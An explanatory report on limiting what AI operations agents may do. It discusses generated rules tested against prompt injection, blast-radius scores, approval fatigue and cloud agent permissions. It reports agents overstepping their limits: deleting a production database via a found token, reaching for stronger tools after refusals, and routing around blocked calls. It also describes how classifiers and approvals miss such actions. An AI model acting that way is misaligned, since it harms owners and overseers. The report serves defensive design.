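The dots mean "and then". The first line stores the list of deployments under the name `seen`, and `is_latest` is a short piece of code that checks the agent's choice against that list. The agent can't roll back before reading the list, pick an older deployment, or roll back twice. A similar rule could require the agent to check response times between restarts.

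To test Sapien, the researchers assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent completely, then looked for any sequence of permitted calls that achieved the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of short office, travel and banking tasks, Sapien's rules blocked 93.2% to 95.2% of 949 attacks, depending on the model. A list of permitted tools written for each task blocked 82.7% to 86.8%. The difference was greater on Toolathlon, whose tasks are longer and where the attacks used the same tools as the task itself. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien blocked 64.6% of the 212 Toolathlon attacks and the tool list blocked 32.4%.

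These figures probably overstate how much the sequences contribute. The tool list ignored arguments, while Sapien checks both arguments and order, and Tiffany and colleagues didn't test a version that checks only arguments. Some of the gain may therefore come from argument checks, which Conseca or a typed action could also make. Of the attacks Sapien missed on Toolathlon, 84% depended mainly on what a text meant, such as a false statement in a report, and fixed code can't check meaning.

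*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that researchers should measure wrongly refused actions and delays as well as blocked attacks. On AgentDojo, agents with Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than unrestricted agents. On the full Toolathlon benchmark, their success rate was within 4% of the unrestricted agent's. Delay is a bigger problem for operations, because writing the rules took an average of 148 seconds per Toolathlon task, longer than an engineer needs to roll back checkout's settings.

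### Whether a model can write rules for a model

One objection to both systems is that if we don't trust a model to limit itself, we have little reason to trust a model to write the limits.

According to Tiffany and colleagues, the model that writes the rules reads only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so it never sees text that an attacker plants in an email or a log. They add that its job is much narrower than the agent's, because it translates one request into rules, while the agent takes dozens of steps and can drift a little further from the request with each one.

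The first reason is good if the request comes from a trusted person, but an operations agent's requests often don't. When checkout slows down at night, the request may be an alert or a customer's ticket, and an outsider may have written part of the text. Passing the ticket to the rule-writing model would let the outsider influence the rules. The shop can avoid this by using a fixed request for each type of alert, such as "restore checkout's normal response time", and leaving out the ticket's text.

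Sapien deliberately makes an exception that raises the same problem. If the user tells the agent to do whatever a certain document says, Sapien waits for the agent to fetch the document and then writes rules from it. Tiffany and colleagues defend this by arguing that the user has delegated the decision to whoever writes the document. The exception may be reasonable for a personal to-do list, but it would be a mistake for support tickets.

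The second reason is weaker. Models do make mistakes when they write permissions. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark, AuthBench, in which leading models withheld access that a task needed and granted access it didn't need. In Sapien's tests, the same model wrote the rules and carried out the task, so any misreading of the request may have affected both. When a request is vague, Sapien writes rules broad enough to permit every reasonable reading of it. The rules may therefore give the least protection when the target is unclear, which is when UnderSpecBench's agents overstepped most.

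Generated rules also can't make a coarse tool safe. Sapien can easily check the recipient and amount of a payment, but it can't reliably check an arbitrary program the agent tries to run. In the Toolathlon tests, the researchers blocked every agent from using the tool that runs Python code.

The circularity does little harm if generated rules can only narrow limits that people have already set. A bad rule might then block a useful repair or fail to add protection, but it couldn't give the agent new permissions. Tsai and Bagdasarian expect developers to combine generated rules with human-set limits in this way. They also suggest that ordinary access controls may suit agents with a limited purpose. The shop's `checkout-repair` agent makes only a handful of different repairs, so typed actions should be enough for it. Generated rules make more sense for an assistant that engineers use for all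 sorts of jobs.

### Eight actions for the checkout agent

The shop still has to decide which typed actions to write, and least privilege doesn't always identify a single set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permissions that Microsoft and Google publish for their online services. For 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to data such as email and files, more than one set of permissions was minimal, and the alternatives allowed different operations. The same was true of 3.2% of tasks on Google's services. Ranking permissions by level didn't settle the choice either, because on Microsoft's own scale a grant that reached 355 endpoints (addresses that accept requests) had the same level as one that reached 11.

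The shop would face the same problem if either more copies or older settings could cure a slow checkout, since neither permission includes the other. It has to compare what each action could damage and how well agents tend to use it. On that basis, it might decide as follows:

| Action | Decision | Reasons and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Read checkout's metrics, settings and deployment records | Allow | This changes nothing, and the agent needs the information to choose a repair. The shop removes passwords first. |
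| Preview a rollback | Allow | The preview lists what would change. The shop should first confirm that it really writes nothing, given what Prisma's "diff" command did. |
| Restart checkout | Allow with limits | One copy at a time, with a check of response times in between, and each copy only once per incident. A restart can interrupt payments in progress. |
| Change the number of copies | Allow with limits | From the usual number up to 10. Too few would slow checkout further, and too many could use up the order database's connections. |
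| Restore the previous settings or version | Allow with limits | Only the latest deployment, and once per incident. The program refuses if this would undo a security fix, or if the order database's structure has changed since. |
| Empty the shared cache | Forbid | Four other services use the cache, and all of them could slow down at once while it refills. |
| Silence the checkout alert | Forbid | This repairs nothing and could hide a failed repair from the engineer on call. |
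| Delete old orders to speed up the database | Forbid | Nobody can rebuild the orders if the agent is wrong and the backups fail too. |

The three limited actions all affect the kinds of system where UnderSpecBench's agents overstepped most. But the program fixes the target and range of each action, so the agent has much less to guess than it would with an unrestricted command line, where the UnderSpecBench result would be a strong argument against allowing these actions. Restarts and extra copies are also the repairs that the models tested by Qi and colleagues chose most reliably.

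Several limits apply to a whole incident, so the program that carries out the actions has to count them. The agent could lose count if its session restarted. If a request times out, the program should count it as successful until it can find out what happened.

When Sapien refuses an action, it tells the agent which rule it broke. On Toolathlon, agents got past 84% of refusals within one more try, usually by proposing something the rules allowed. But a refusal is also a failed call, and agents in ToolPrivBench turned to more powerful tools after calls failed. The PocketOS agent did something similar when its credentials didn't match. The shop can explain the refusal, as long as the agent has no access to a more powerful tool or a forgotten token. After a second refusal, the program should wake the engineer.

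The ban on clearing the shared cache is the closest of the eight decisions. If the cache slows checkout every month, the ban means that someone has to get out of bed every month to do a routine job. The checkout team could instead write a narrower action that removes only checkout's entries and leaves those of the other four services in place. The shop could then put this action in the "allow with limits" group.

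## Estimating the damage and deciding what needs approval

The shop set its limits on restarts and rollbacks by judgement, before any incident. During an incident, software can also use the current state of the system to estimate how much damage an action would do, and hold the action back if the estimate is too high. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes one such method, GuardedAct, which carries out some repairs at once and sends the rest to a person.

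### A formula for blast radius

GuardedAct takes in a diagnosis, a map of service dependencies, and recent telemetry. A language model then proposes several repairs from five typed actions: restarting a service, draining it (sending it no new work), shifting its traffic elsewhere, limiting its request rate, or rolling back its configuration. A simulator tries each proposal on a simplified copy of the system. Stand-in programs replay the last five minutes of telemetry, and the simulator follows the effects through dependent services for 60 simulated seconds.

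The blast radius *B* of an action is a sum with one term for each service within three steps of the target on the map:

*B* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + …

The weight *w* is the service's share of traffic on a scale from 0 to 1. The chance *p* that the action degrades the service is the fraction of the simulated minute that the service spends degraded. A service is degraded if its error rate has risen by more than five percentage points or its 99th-percentile response time has risen by more than 50%. The sum is therefore a count of the affected services, weighted by their traffic and their chance of being degraded.

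Suppose an action on checkout would affect three services with weights of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2, and the chances of degrading them are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Its blast radius is:

(1.0 × 0.1) + (0.6 × 0.3) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.38

A second formula combines this with how easily someone could undo the action. Cai and colleagues call the result rollback confidence:

*RC* = 1 − (*B* / *B*ₘₐₓ) × (1 − *r*)

*B*ₘₐₓ is the largest blast radius among the proposals for the current incident. The reversibility *r* depends only on the type of action. The researchers used 30 hand-labelled past recoveries to set *r* at 0.90 for a configuration rollback, 0.45 for limiting requests, 0.30 for shifting traffic, 0.20 for draining and 0.10 for a restart. An action runs automatically if its rollback confidence is at least 0.6, a threshold that operators can change.

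If the largest blast radius in the example is 0.5, the action's blast radius of 0.38 is 0.38 / 0.5 = 0.76 of the largest. A restart then scores 1 − 0.76 × 0.90, or about 0.32, and goes to a person for approval. A configuration rollback with the same blast radius scores 1 − 0.76 × 0.10, or about 0.92, and runs without approval.

### Five hundred trials

Cai and colleagues tested GuardedAct on a demonstration social network, running 100 trials for each of five kinds of fault. They compared it with a fixed runbook, a model that carried out its own repairs directly, and the same model limited to the five typed actions but without the simulator or the threshold.

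| Method | Recovered within five minutes | Unaffected services that the repair degraded | Average recovery time | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model acting directly | 64.0% | 25.6% | 59.6 s | 0% |
| Fixed runbook | 66.0% | 19.8% | 60.0 s | 0% |
| Typed actions only | 78.0% | 14.2% | 52.6 s | 0% |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 61.4 s | 35.0% |

GuardedAct did best on recovery and caused the least collateral damage. But typed actions alone account for more than half of the drop in damage, from 25.6% to 14.2%, and they don't require a simulator.

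The recovery times are unrealistically short for a system that refers a third of its actions to people. GuardedAct took 8.8 seconds longer than typed actions alone, and the simulator accounts for 8.2 seconds of that. The reviewers therefore seem to have added almost no time, but an on-call engineer woken at night would take longer. Cai and colleagues also don't describe the reviewers or their decisions, so some of the 87.4% may be due to them rather than the formula.

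Raising the threshold reduces damage but adds delay. When the researchers raised it from 0.3 to 0.9, the rate of harm fell from 12% to below 2%, but recovery fell from 94% to 65% and the share of actions sent to people rose from 5% to 80%. They recommend a setting between 0.55 and 0.70.

Another of their results is hard to reconcile with this one. When they removed the threshold, recovery fell by 14 to 20 points, which they attribute to risky repairs causing new failures. Yet loosening it to 0.3, which sends only 5% of actions to people, raised recovery to 94%. Both results can be true only if that 5% would do an enormous amount of harm when not sent to people.

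The model was also about as capable as GPT-4, well behind the models that now lead the repair benchmarks. A better model would propose fewer bad repairs, so the simulator would have fewer to catch.

### Where the score goes wrong

The score's biggest flaw is that it compares each action only with the other proposals. In the example, the restart scored 0.32 and went to a person. If the model had also proposed something with a blast radius of 1.0, the same restart would have scored 1 − 0.38 × 0.90, or about 0.66, and run automatically, though it would be no safer. If the model proposes only one repair, that repair's blast radius is the maximum, so even a restart with a tiny blast radius scores 0.10 and goes to a person.

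Dividing by a fixed maximum would solve this. GuardedAct already has something close to one. It labels each action as low, medium or high risk by comparing it with 50 past incidents, but its published decision rule doesn't use the label.

The formula also keeps rollback confidence from ever falling below an action's reversibility. A configuration rollback therefore always scores at least 0.90, so under the recommended settings it always runs, whatever the simulator finds. If an attacker tricks the agent into restoring an old configuration that reopens a security hole, GuardedAct won't stop the rollback.

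The blast radius measures only slowdowns and errors, so it doesn't include lost data. Deleting three years of old orders might make checkout faster, in which case the blast radius would be zero and the rollback confidence would therefore be 1, even with a reversibility of zero. Deletion isn't one of GuardedAct's five actions, so this couldn't affect the test, but an organisation that added actions would need a separate rule for any that touch stored data.

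Cai and colleagues also acknowledge that the map of dependencies may be incomplete, and that a repair that looks harmless in the simulator may still run on the wrong service. The two quantities they chose, the size of the effect and the ease of undoing it, are sensible. The shop could use the score to choose between repairs it already permits, but it shouldn't use the score to decide which repairs to permit.

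### A mistyped command at Amazon

On 28 February 2017, engineers on Amazon's storage service, S3, were investigating why its billing system was slow. One of them followed an established procedure and entered a command to remove a few servers. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), one of the inputs was wrong, and the command removed more servers than the engineer intended.

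Some of those servers supported the index that locates every stored object in the region, and others supported the subsystem that finds room for new objects. S3 couldn't serve any requests while both systems restarted completely. It was working normally again at 1:54 pm, more than four hours after the command. The outage also affected other AWS services that depended on S3, and products such as Slack and Trello (King, 2017). For the first two hours, AWS couldn't update its status page properly because the program that controls the page also relied on S3.

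A narrower credential would not have helped, because the engineer needed permission to remove servers. A simulator might well have missed the danger too. AWS hadn't fully restarted either subsystem in its larger regions for many years, so recent telemetry would have had no data on a full restart. S3 had also grown so much that the restart took longer than anyone expected, and a simulation covering only one minute would not have shown that recovery would take four hours.

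AWS changed the tool so that it removes servers more slowly and refuses any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum capacity. It began checking its other tools for similar safeguards. It also brought forward work to split the index into cells, smaller parts that restart faster and limit how far a failure spreads. AWS didn't list a second reviewer among the remedies, although it did choose peer review after the Cost Explorer interruption. The new limits apply whether a person, a script or an agent enters the command, and nobody has to foresee the particular mistake.

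### Limits that need no prediction

The shop can apply the same approach to its agent, starting with separate accounts. A credential for one cloud account normally doesn't work in another unless somebody grants it access. If checkout, the order database and the backups each have their own account, a wrong command in the checkout account can't reach the other two. Shared tools, such as the deployment tool that serves all 30 services, can undo this separation, so the shop has to check which programs hold credentials for more than one account.

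A rate cap limits how fast damage can spread. Suppose checkout runs as eight copies and the program allows one restart every two minutes. Restarting all of them takes at least 14 minutes, which leaves time to stop after the first or second restart if successful test purchases drop. The cap is useful only if a person or program is monitoring the restarts and can halt them.

A minimum capacity rule protects the service when nobody is watching. The program could refuse any action that would leave fewer than six copies serving customers. It has to count copies that are restarting or have crashed as unavailable, and apply the minimum to every action that can reduce the number of working copies.

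The best protection against mistaken deletions is a delay. The storage service marks the data as deleted, hides it, and erases it only after a set period, such as the 48 hours that Railway uses. The delay has to cover every way a program can delete data, which Railway's didn't when PocketOS lost its database. A delay is a problem when the shop needs to erase data quickly, for example at a customer's request. It also doesn't protect against the agent overwriting good values with wrong ones.

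Backups that the agent can't reach also help the shop recover from wrong values. The account that holds them should let the backup program add new copies but not erase old ones, since someone might hijack the program or the agent might find the program's credentials. Hourly copies limit the loss to about an hour of orders, provided the shop has tested restoring from them.

With these limits in place, the shop can work out the worst case without predicting what the agent will do, which gives a much firmer estimate than a score of 0.32. An attacker who controlled the acting agent for an entire 20-minute lease could restart each copy of checkout once, change the number of copies within the permitted range and carry out one rollback. Some customers would lose a payment in progress, and checkout might run an older version until morning, but the order database would be intact.

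The estimate depends on the rules having no gaps, which is difficult to check by hand. Greenlight, AWS's new service for enforcing rules on agents, uses automated reasoning, a branch of computer science that proves statements with mathematical logic. Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, reports that Greenlight checks a customer's rules for gaps and conflicts, including combinations of access that could permit an unintended action. Wheatley contrasts this with testing an agent one scenario at a time, which becomes impossible when the agent performs thousands of tasks a day. A proof that no permitted sequence of actions leaves fewer than six copies running would give stronger assurance than any number of trials, but it would not show that six copies are enough for a busy Saturday.

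Structural limits can't recall information that has already left the company, so they are no substitute for limiting what the agent reads. They also block useful work. A minimum-capacity rule could stop an engineer from removing a group of corrupted servers in an emergency, so engineers need a way to bypass the rule with credentials that the agent can't use.

### Which actions should wait for a person

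Requiring approval makes customers wait and takes up an engineer's attention, so the shop should require it only where it helps. If the limits keep the worst case tolerable and someone can reverse the action within minutes, the agent can act first and report afterwards. This applies to running more copies of checkout, restoring its previous settings and restarting it one copy at a time. A restart can't strictly be reversed, but its effects pass on their own.

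At the other extreme, the ceiling already rules out some actions, such as deleting the order database and its backups. Requiring approval for these would be too weak a protection, because someone could approve one with a careless click.

Approval is useful for the remaining actions. At the shop, one of these might be returning checkout to its previous version. The engineer can redeploy the new version in a few minutes, but until then the rollback removes everything else in that release. If the release introduced gift cards, some customers may already have bought them, and the agent may not know what happens to those cards under the old version. The engineer probably does, which is a better reason to involve a person than a general feeling that the action is risky.

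If nobody answers an approval request, the action shouldn't run. The program can pass the request to a second engineer after ten minutes, while the agent continues with repairs that need no approval.

### How carefully people approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. This figure is the usual evidence that people approve too easily. Anthropic calls the problem approval fatigue, meaning that people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to them.

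A 93% approval rate doesn't show whether users are paying attention unless you also know which prompts they should have refused. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 prompts are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 990 of them, or 99%, and someone who never reads the prompts would approve all 1,000. Users who approve 93% refuse 70 prompts, which might include all ten dangerous ones or none.

Anthropic later ran that experiment. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports on 1,053 paid testers who did coding work in a test environment. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

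The decline is good evidence of fatigue. But more than four in five testers approved the command even early on, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. The testers also had little to lose, because the code wasn't theirs and the project wasn't real. An engineer responsible for a live shop would presumably check more carefully, though nobody has measured by how much.

The same article compares the testers with auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, judges each action and blocks those it considers unsafe. It blocked 89% of the same commands. That figure may be optimistic, because Anthropic was arguing for turning auto mode on by default, and clearly dangerous commands are the easiest kind for a model to recognise. In a March test on real overreach, the classifier missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude Code had gone beyond what Anthropic's employees wanted. In most of the misses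 that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, despite a human detection rate of 13.6%. The August article helps explain why. By then, users approved 97% of individual permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work. Some of those rejections must have been about taste rather than safety, but people do seem to read a request when it comes rarely and describes a whole piece of work.

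A company that requires approval only when the agent tries to restore an older version might send its engineers two or three requests a month, so they shouldn't get tired of them. A second model could help review the many smaller actions, but it would have less information than it does in a coding tool. Anthropic's classifier infers what is authorised from the user's messages, and an agent that responds to an alert at night has no user. Someone would have to write down the intended limits for the second model, and a typed action can usually enforce those limits directly.

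### Azure SRE Agent and AWS DevOps Agent

Two large cloud providers have built approval into their operations agents in quite different ways. The administrator of Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent makes one choice about permissions and another about approval. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services running.)

The permission level is either Reader, for diagnosis, or Privileged, which also lets the agent modify resources of the types it finds in the groups it manages. According to Microsoft's *Agent Permissions*, even a Reader agent can acknowledge and close alerts and change monitoring settings across a whole subscription, Azure's equivalent of an account. The shop decided to forbid its agent from silencing alerts, so it would have to remove this default access.

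The agent's run mode is either Review, in which it proposes a change and waits for approval, or Autonomous, in which it makes the change and then reports it. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and describes it as the default, but the same page gives Autonomous as the default for incident response plans, the rules that start the agent when an alert arrives. A new plan may therefore let the agent make changes without approval. Review mode also covers only changes to Azure infrastructure. The agent can still send an email or post in a chat without asking, so Review mode doesn't prevent it from sending customers' details to the wrong recipient.

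If the agent lacks a permission, it can ask to borrow an administrator's. The button then reads "Grant permissions" instead of "Approve action", and clicking it lets the agent act with the administrator's rights rather than its own limited ones. During what Microsoft calls a deep investigation, the agent reuses the borrowed token for every operation, so one click can cover steps the administrator hasn't seen. A Reader agent's effective authority therefore includes any permissions an administrator can be persuaded to lend it.

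Before August 2026, AWS DevOps Agent's tools could open tickets and support cases but make no other changes. AWS listed this restriction first among its safeguards against prompt injection. A customer who turns on write actions gives up that safeguard and relies on approval, narrow temporary credentials and AWS's list of supported operations. Customers must register a role and separately enable the feature, so they are unlikely to turn on write actions by accident.

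| | Azure SRE Agent | AWS DevOps Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Changes without approval | Yes, in Autonomous mode | None |
| Range of changes | Almost any Azure command that its credential allows | Only operations on AWS's list |
| Credential for an approved change | The agent's own, or an administrator's | A temporary one for that operation and its resources |
| Refused even with approval | Deletions, commands for the store of secrets, changes to resources with a read-only lock | Deletions, changes to permissions boundaries, giving a role to a new machine or program |

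The refusals in the last row show that the companies differ in how they treat permission to grant permissions. Takayama reports that AWS's agent won't start a machine or program that has its own role, because that could indirectly widen what the agent can do. Under this rule, the shop's agent could not have started a program with the backup service's rights. Microsoft, by contrast, lists the command that assigns roles as an example of a change its agent can make. The agent needs a credential that allows this, but an administrator who clicks "Grant permissions" may well have one.

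AWS's design is safer when the approver makes a mistake, because a wrong approval releases only one operation. However, its agent can't even restart checkout while everyone is asleep. Azure's agent can, and an administrator can use a custom role to limit it to a few operations. But a role can't express rules such as "one copy at a time", so the shop would have to enforce those elsewhere.

The products also differ in how clearly they define the approver. Microsoft lets a Standard User ask the agent for a change, but only an Administrator can approve it. It suggests the Standard User role for engineers who respond to incidents and the Administrator role for managers, cloud administrators and incident commanders. A Standard User's request therefore needs a second person's approval, though an Administrator can request and approve the same change alone. The Administrator role also includes the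 right to edit the agent's response plans and connections. The shop might prefer to let the engineer on call approve a rollback without also letting that engineer rewrite the agent's rules.

Microsoft advises starting in Review mode for two to four weeks, then switching to Autonomous for the kinds of change that people consistently approve. Consistent approval is weak evidence if people approve nearly everything. A better guide would be whether the approved repairs worked and what else they affected.

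### What the approver needs to see

Microsoft's documentation contains two sample approval requests, both to restart a web application that is short of memory. One warns that the restart may cause 30 to 60 seconds of downtime but gives little evidence that a restart is needed. The other explains that memory use has climbed since 1:30 am, that nobody has deployed anything recently and that a restart solved a similar problem in January, but it doesn't mention downtime. An approver needs both the warning and the evidence, and it would also help to know how long the January fix lasted, because a restart clears the memory whatever the cause and the shortage may return an hour later.

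In two publicly reported accidents, at DataTalks.Club and in the Prisma case, nothing in the command's name showed that it would wipe live data. So the request should also state the exact target, whether it is live, and what the command will change. A program should look up these facts when it writes the request, because the agent may be wrong about them, as the one at PocketOS was.

For a return to checkout's previous version, the engineer might see this:

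```
RESTORE CHECKOUT'S PREVIOUS VERSION

Target:      checkout, LIVE shop, all 8 copies, one at a time
Change:      version 412 back to version 411
Also lost:   gift-card payments (new in 412)
To reverse:  deploy 412 again, about 6 minutes
Worst case:  some payments in progress fail
Stored data: no change
Credential:  checkout-repair, this rollback only, for 20 minutes

For:         test purchases slowed from 0.8 s to 6.1 s after 412
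Against:     two other services slowed at the same time
Unverified:  3 log lines containing customers' text

If nobody answers in 10 minutes: no rollback, call second engineer

Agent's explanation: [open]
```

The "Against" line is there because agents tend to settle on the first plausible cause. Here it should lead the engineer to consider the shared cache. The program can produce this line itself by checking which other services slowed down at about the same time.

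The approval request puts the agent's explanation last, and the engineer has to open it to read it. Anthropic withholds the agent's account of its own actions from its classifier because that account might lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also withholds tool outputs, because planted text arrives through them. An engineer needs some of this material to judge a diagnosis, but Pasquini and colleagues found that a hijacked agent's explanation can be very convincing, so the engineer should check the facts before reading it.

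The shop can also test whether its engineers read the requests. Every few weeks, the program could send one that should be refused, such as a request that targets the wrong service, and carry out nothing if someone approves it. Anthropic's experiment worked this way. If the on-call engineers usually approve the false request, the shop should assume the approval gate only delays actions, and shouldn't rely on it to prevent anything the other limits don't already cover.

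## Weighing gain against loss, and changing the grant over time

To decide how much authority to grant, the shop can estimate the yearly gains and losses from each possible grant in dollars and compare the totals.

### Three grants for one shop

For any grant:

net value = faster repair − ordinary errors − rare disasters − hijacking

Each loss in the formula is an expected cost, meaning its size multiplied by the number of times a year the shop expects it. The figures in this example are invented. The shop has 300 incidents a year, and each minute of outage costs it $500. A read-only agent shortens the average outage by 10 minutes. A limited repair agent, which can also make reversible changes to one service, shortens it by 25 minutes. A full operator, with an engineer's rights across the whole shop, shortens it by 28 minutes.

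Both agents that can make changes get the repair wrong in 2% of incidents, at a cost of $20,000 each time. The full operator also deletes irreplaceable data in 0.1% of incidents, at a cost of $10 million each time. An attacker has a 1% chance of hijacking the agent each year. That would cost $200,000 with read-only access, $500,000 with limited repair and $30 million with the full operator's role.

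| Per year | Read-only | Limited repair | Full operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster repair | $1,500,000 | $3,750,000 | $4,200,000 |
| Ordinary errors | 0 | −$120,000 | −$120,000 |
| Deletions | 0 | 0 | −$3,000,000 |
| Hijacking | −$2,000 | −$5,000 | −$300,000 |
| Net value | $1,498,000 | $3,625,000 | $780,000 |

Limited repair is clearly the better choice. The full operator saves three more minutes per incident, which is worth $450,000 a year, but its expected deletions cost more than six times that.

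A shop that chose the full operator might not notice its mistake for years. The chance of getting through a year without a deletion is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. In nearly all years without a deletion, the shop would be $450,000 better off than with limited repair, and the people who had argued for the wider role would seem to have been right.

### What a clean record can prove

Even if 0.1% is too pessimistic, the full operator is the better choice only if it deletes data in fewer than about 1 in 19,400 incidents. If it never deleted anything, it would be worth $3,780,000 a year, or $155,000 more than limited repair. At $10 million per deletion, 0.0155 deletions a year would cancel out that advantage.

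The shop could try to show this from experience. If the true chance of a deletion is *p* per incident, the chance of *n* incidents in a row without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the shop can rule out any *p* that would have made such a clean run less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ to 0.05 shows that the highest rate still compatible with the record is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for turning test results into deployment decisions, gives the exact counts for three common targets. It takes 29 clean trials to show a rate below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

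To show with 95% confidence that the deletion rate is below 1 in 19,400, the shop would need about 58,000 incidents without a deletion, which would take 194 years. If one deletion occurred, it would need about 92,000 incidents in total. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the exact version of this calculation to software agents, notes that the confidence level and the acceptable failure rate are separate choices. The shop can accept less than 95% confidence, but that doesn't change how rare deletions have to be.

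Even 194 years is optimistic, because the rule assumes that incidents are independent and that future ones will resemble past ones. If the provider replaces the model twice a year, each version handles 150 of the shop's incidents, and a clean record over that many shows only that the rate is below 2%. A vendor with a thousand similar customers could collect 58,000 incidents in about ten weeks. That would be much better evidence, but customers differ in important ways. The PocketOS deletion, for example, depended on a powerful token in an unrelated file, which other customers' clean records would not have revealed.

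Agents may also fail in ways that testers haven't yet seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) explains that, without assumptions about which inputs arise and how often, nobody can set a useful limit on the probability of such failures before testing begins, because they might be spread across an enormous number of rare situations. The paper's method updates the limit as results come in, and testing stops once the limit is low enough. But the basic version assumes that test cases are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, which is unlikely to be true for a team that deploys new software every week.

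The shop can make much faster progress by reducing the cost of a deletion. Suppose it moves its backups out of the agent's reach, so that a deletion costs $100,000 in lost orders and recovery work. The expected cost of deletions then falls from $3 million to $30,000 a year, as it would if deletions became a hundred times rarer. Proving that lower rate would take a thousand years of clean incidents, but the shop can test a backup this week by restoring it. So the shop should cap the largest possible loss by design rather than infer from a good record that the loss won't happen.

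### When another grant wins

The ranking depends on the inputs, so the shop should vary them. Each row below changes one input and shows the resulting net values in millions of dollars a year.

| Change | Read-only | Limited repair | Full operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 3.63 | 0.78 |
| An outage minute costs $20 | 0.06 | 0.03 | −3.25 |
| An outage minute costs $5,000 | 15.00 | 37.38 | 38.58 |
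| A wrong repair costs $400,000 | 1.50 | 1.35 | −1.50 |
| The yearly chance of hijacking is 10% | 1.48 | 3.58 | −1.92 |
| A deletion costs $100,000 | 1.50 | 3.63 | 3.75 |

Read-only access is the better choice if a minute of outage costs less than about $27, as it may well for an internal reporting tool, or if the agent makes a $20,000 mistake in more than 37% of incidents. Some models in the repair benchmarks chose wrongly more often than that, but many of their wrong choices would have failed without causing further harm.

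The full operator ranks first if an outage minute costs more than about $3,660 and nothing else changes. This is unlikely, because a shop that loses that much per minute would probably also lose far more than $10 million if it lost its order database. If all the costs grow in proportion, the ranking stays the same.

The evidence the shop needs varies just as much. To show that limited repair beats read-only access, the shop has to show an error rate below 37%, and seven clean incidents are enough for that. Showing that the full operator beats limited repair takes 58,000 clean incidents. The numbers differ because the limits on the repair agent keep each mistake small enough that the shop can tolerate a few and learn from them.

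### Where the calculation is weak

The probabilities are guesses, and the full operator's result depends heavily on them. It is worth $3.75 million a year if deletions happen in 1 in 100,000 incidents, but loses $26 million if they happen in 1 in 100. The shop can prefer limited repair without knowing which rate is right, because limited repair gives up at most $155,000 a year, even if the full operator never deletes anything.

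A more serious weakness is that an expected cost averages over outcomes the shop might not survive. If the shop has $5 million in reserve, a $10 million deletion would close it, and it would never collect the savings from later years. Srivastava therefore separates expected loss from stressed loss, the loss in a severe but plausible scenario. To judge stressed loss, an organisation only has to ask whether it could withstand the event, however unlikely. If it couldn't, it should reject the grant even when the expected value is good. With $5 million in reserve, the shop should reject any grant that exposes it to a $30 million hijacking, including the full operator with protected backups in the last row of the table.

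*Metis AI* (2026) goes further and argues that expected value calculations systematically undervalue what an irreversible action gives up, because they treat the decision as a single event. This is a fair objection to the simple formula used here, which assigns no value to keeping options open. A shop can start with limited repair and widen the grant next year, but it can't undo the loss of its orders. A fuller calculation could include the value of keeping options open, so the objection seems to apply more to careless use of expected value than to the method itself.

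The formula also counts only the shop's own losses. When PocketOS lost its database, much of the harm fell on the rental firms and the people waiting for cars. If customers' details leak, the customers may lose more than the shop does. Including an estimate of their losses is better than leaving them out, but some harms should rule out a grant whatever its benefits. Under Srivastava's method, an organisation can't override a categorical prohibition for business benefit, and contextual integrity supports a similar rule. If sending customers' addresses to a model provider breaks the norms under which customers gave them, repairing a fault ten minutes faster doesn't make it acceptable. The shop should first reject grants that break such rules and then compare the rest.

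A narrow grant, however, may prolong a bad outage. An average saving of 25 minutes can hide a night when the agent had found the fix but lacked permission to apply it, and nobody answered the phone for two hours. That night would cost $60,000. But with the original figures, limited repair would have to cause another 95 hours of outage a year before the full operator became the better choice. Putting a second engineer on call is a much cheaper way to prevent such delays than widening the agent's role.

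### Many agents making the same mistake

Suppose the limited grant works well and the shop gives each of its 30 services a repair agent that runs on the same model. The expected number of wrong repairs is the same whether the agents make mistakes separately or together, because expected losses add up, but the worst day is much worse if they make them together. If a faulty metric leads all 30 agents to blame their latest deployments, they could roll back every service at once without any of them exceeding its limits.

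*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulates a similar case with purchasing. Each of fifty agents is allowed to place orders of up to $50,000, and their company tolerates $250,000 in total unrecoverable losses. A price alert then makes it sensible for every agent to buy immediately.

They propose a running account shared by all the agents. Before an action takes effect, a trusted program estimates the loss that would remain after refunds and other recovery. The real loss should exceed this estimate only 5% of the time. In the simulation, the estimate is 52% of the purchase price, so a $15,000 order uses $7,800 of the budget. The program sets that amount aside, confirms it if the order goes through and releases it if the agent cancels. It refuses the order if the agent, its workflow or the company would go over budget. The agents never set the estimates themselves,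 so a hijacked agent can't lower one by describing a final payment as refundable.

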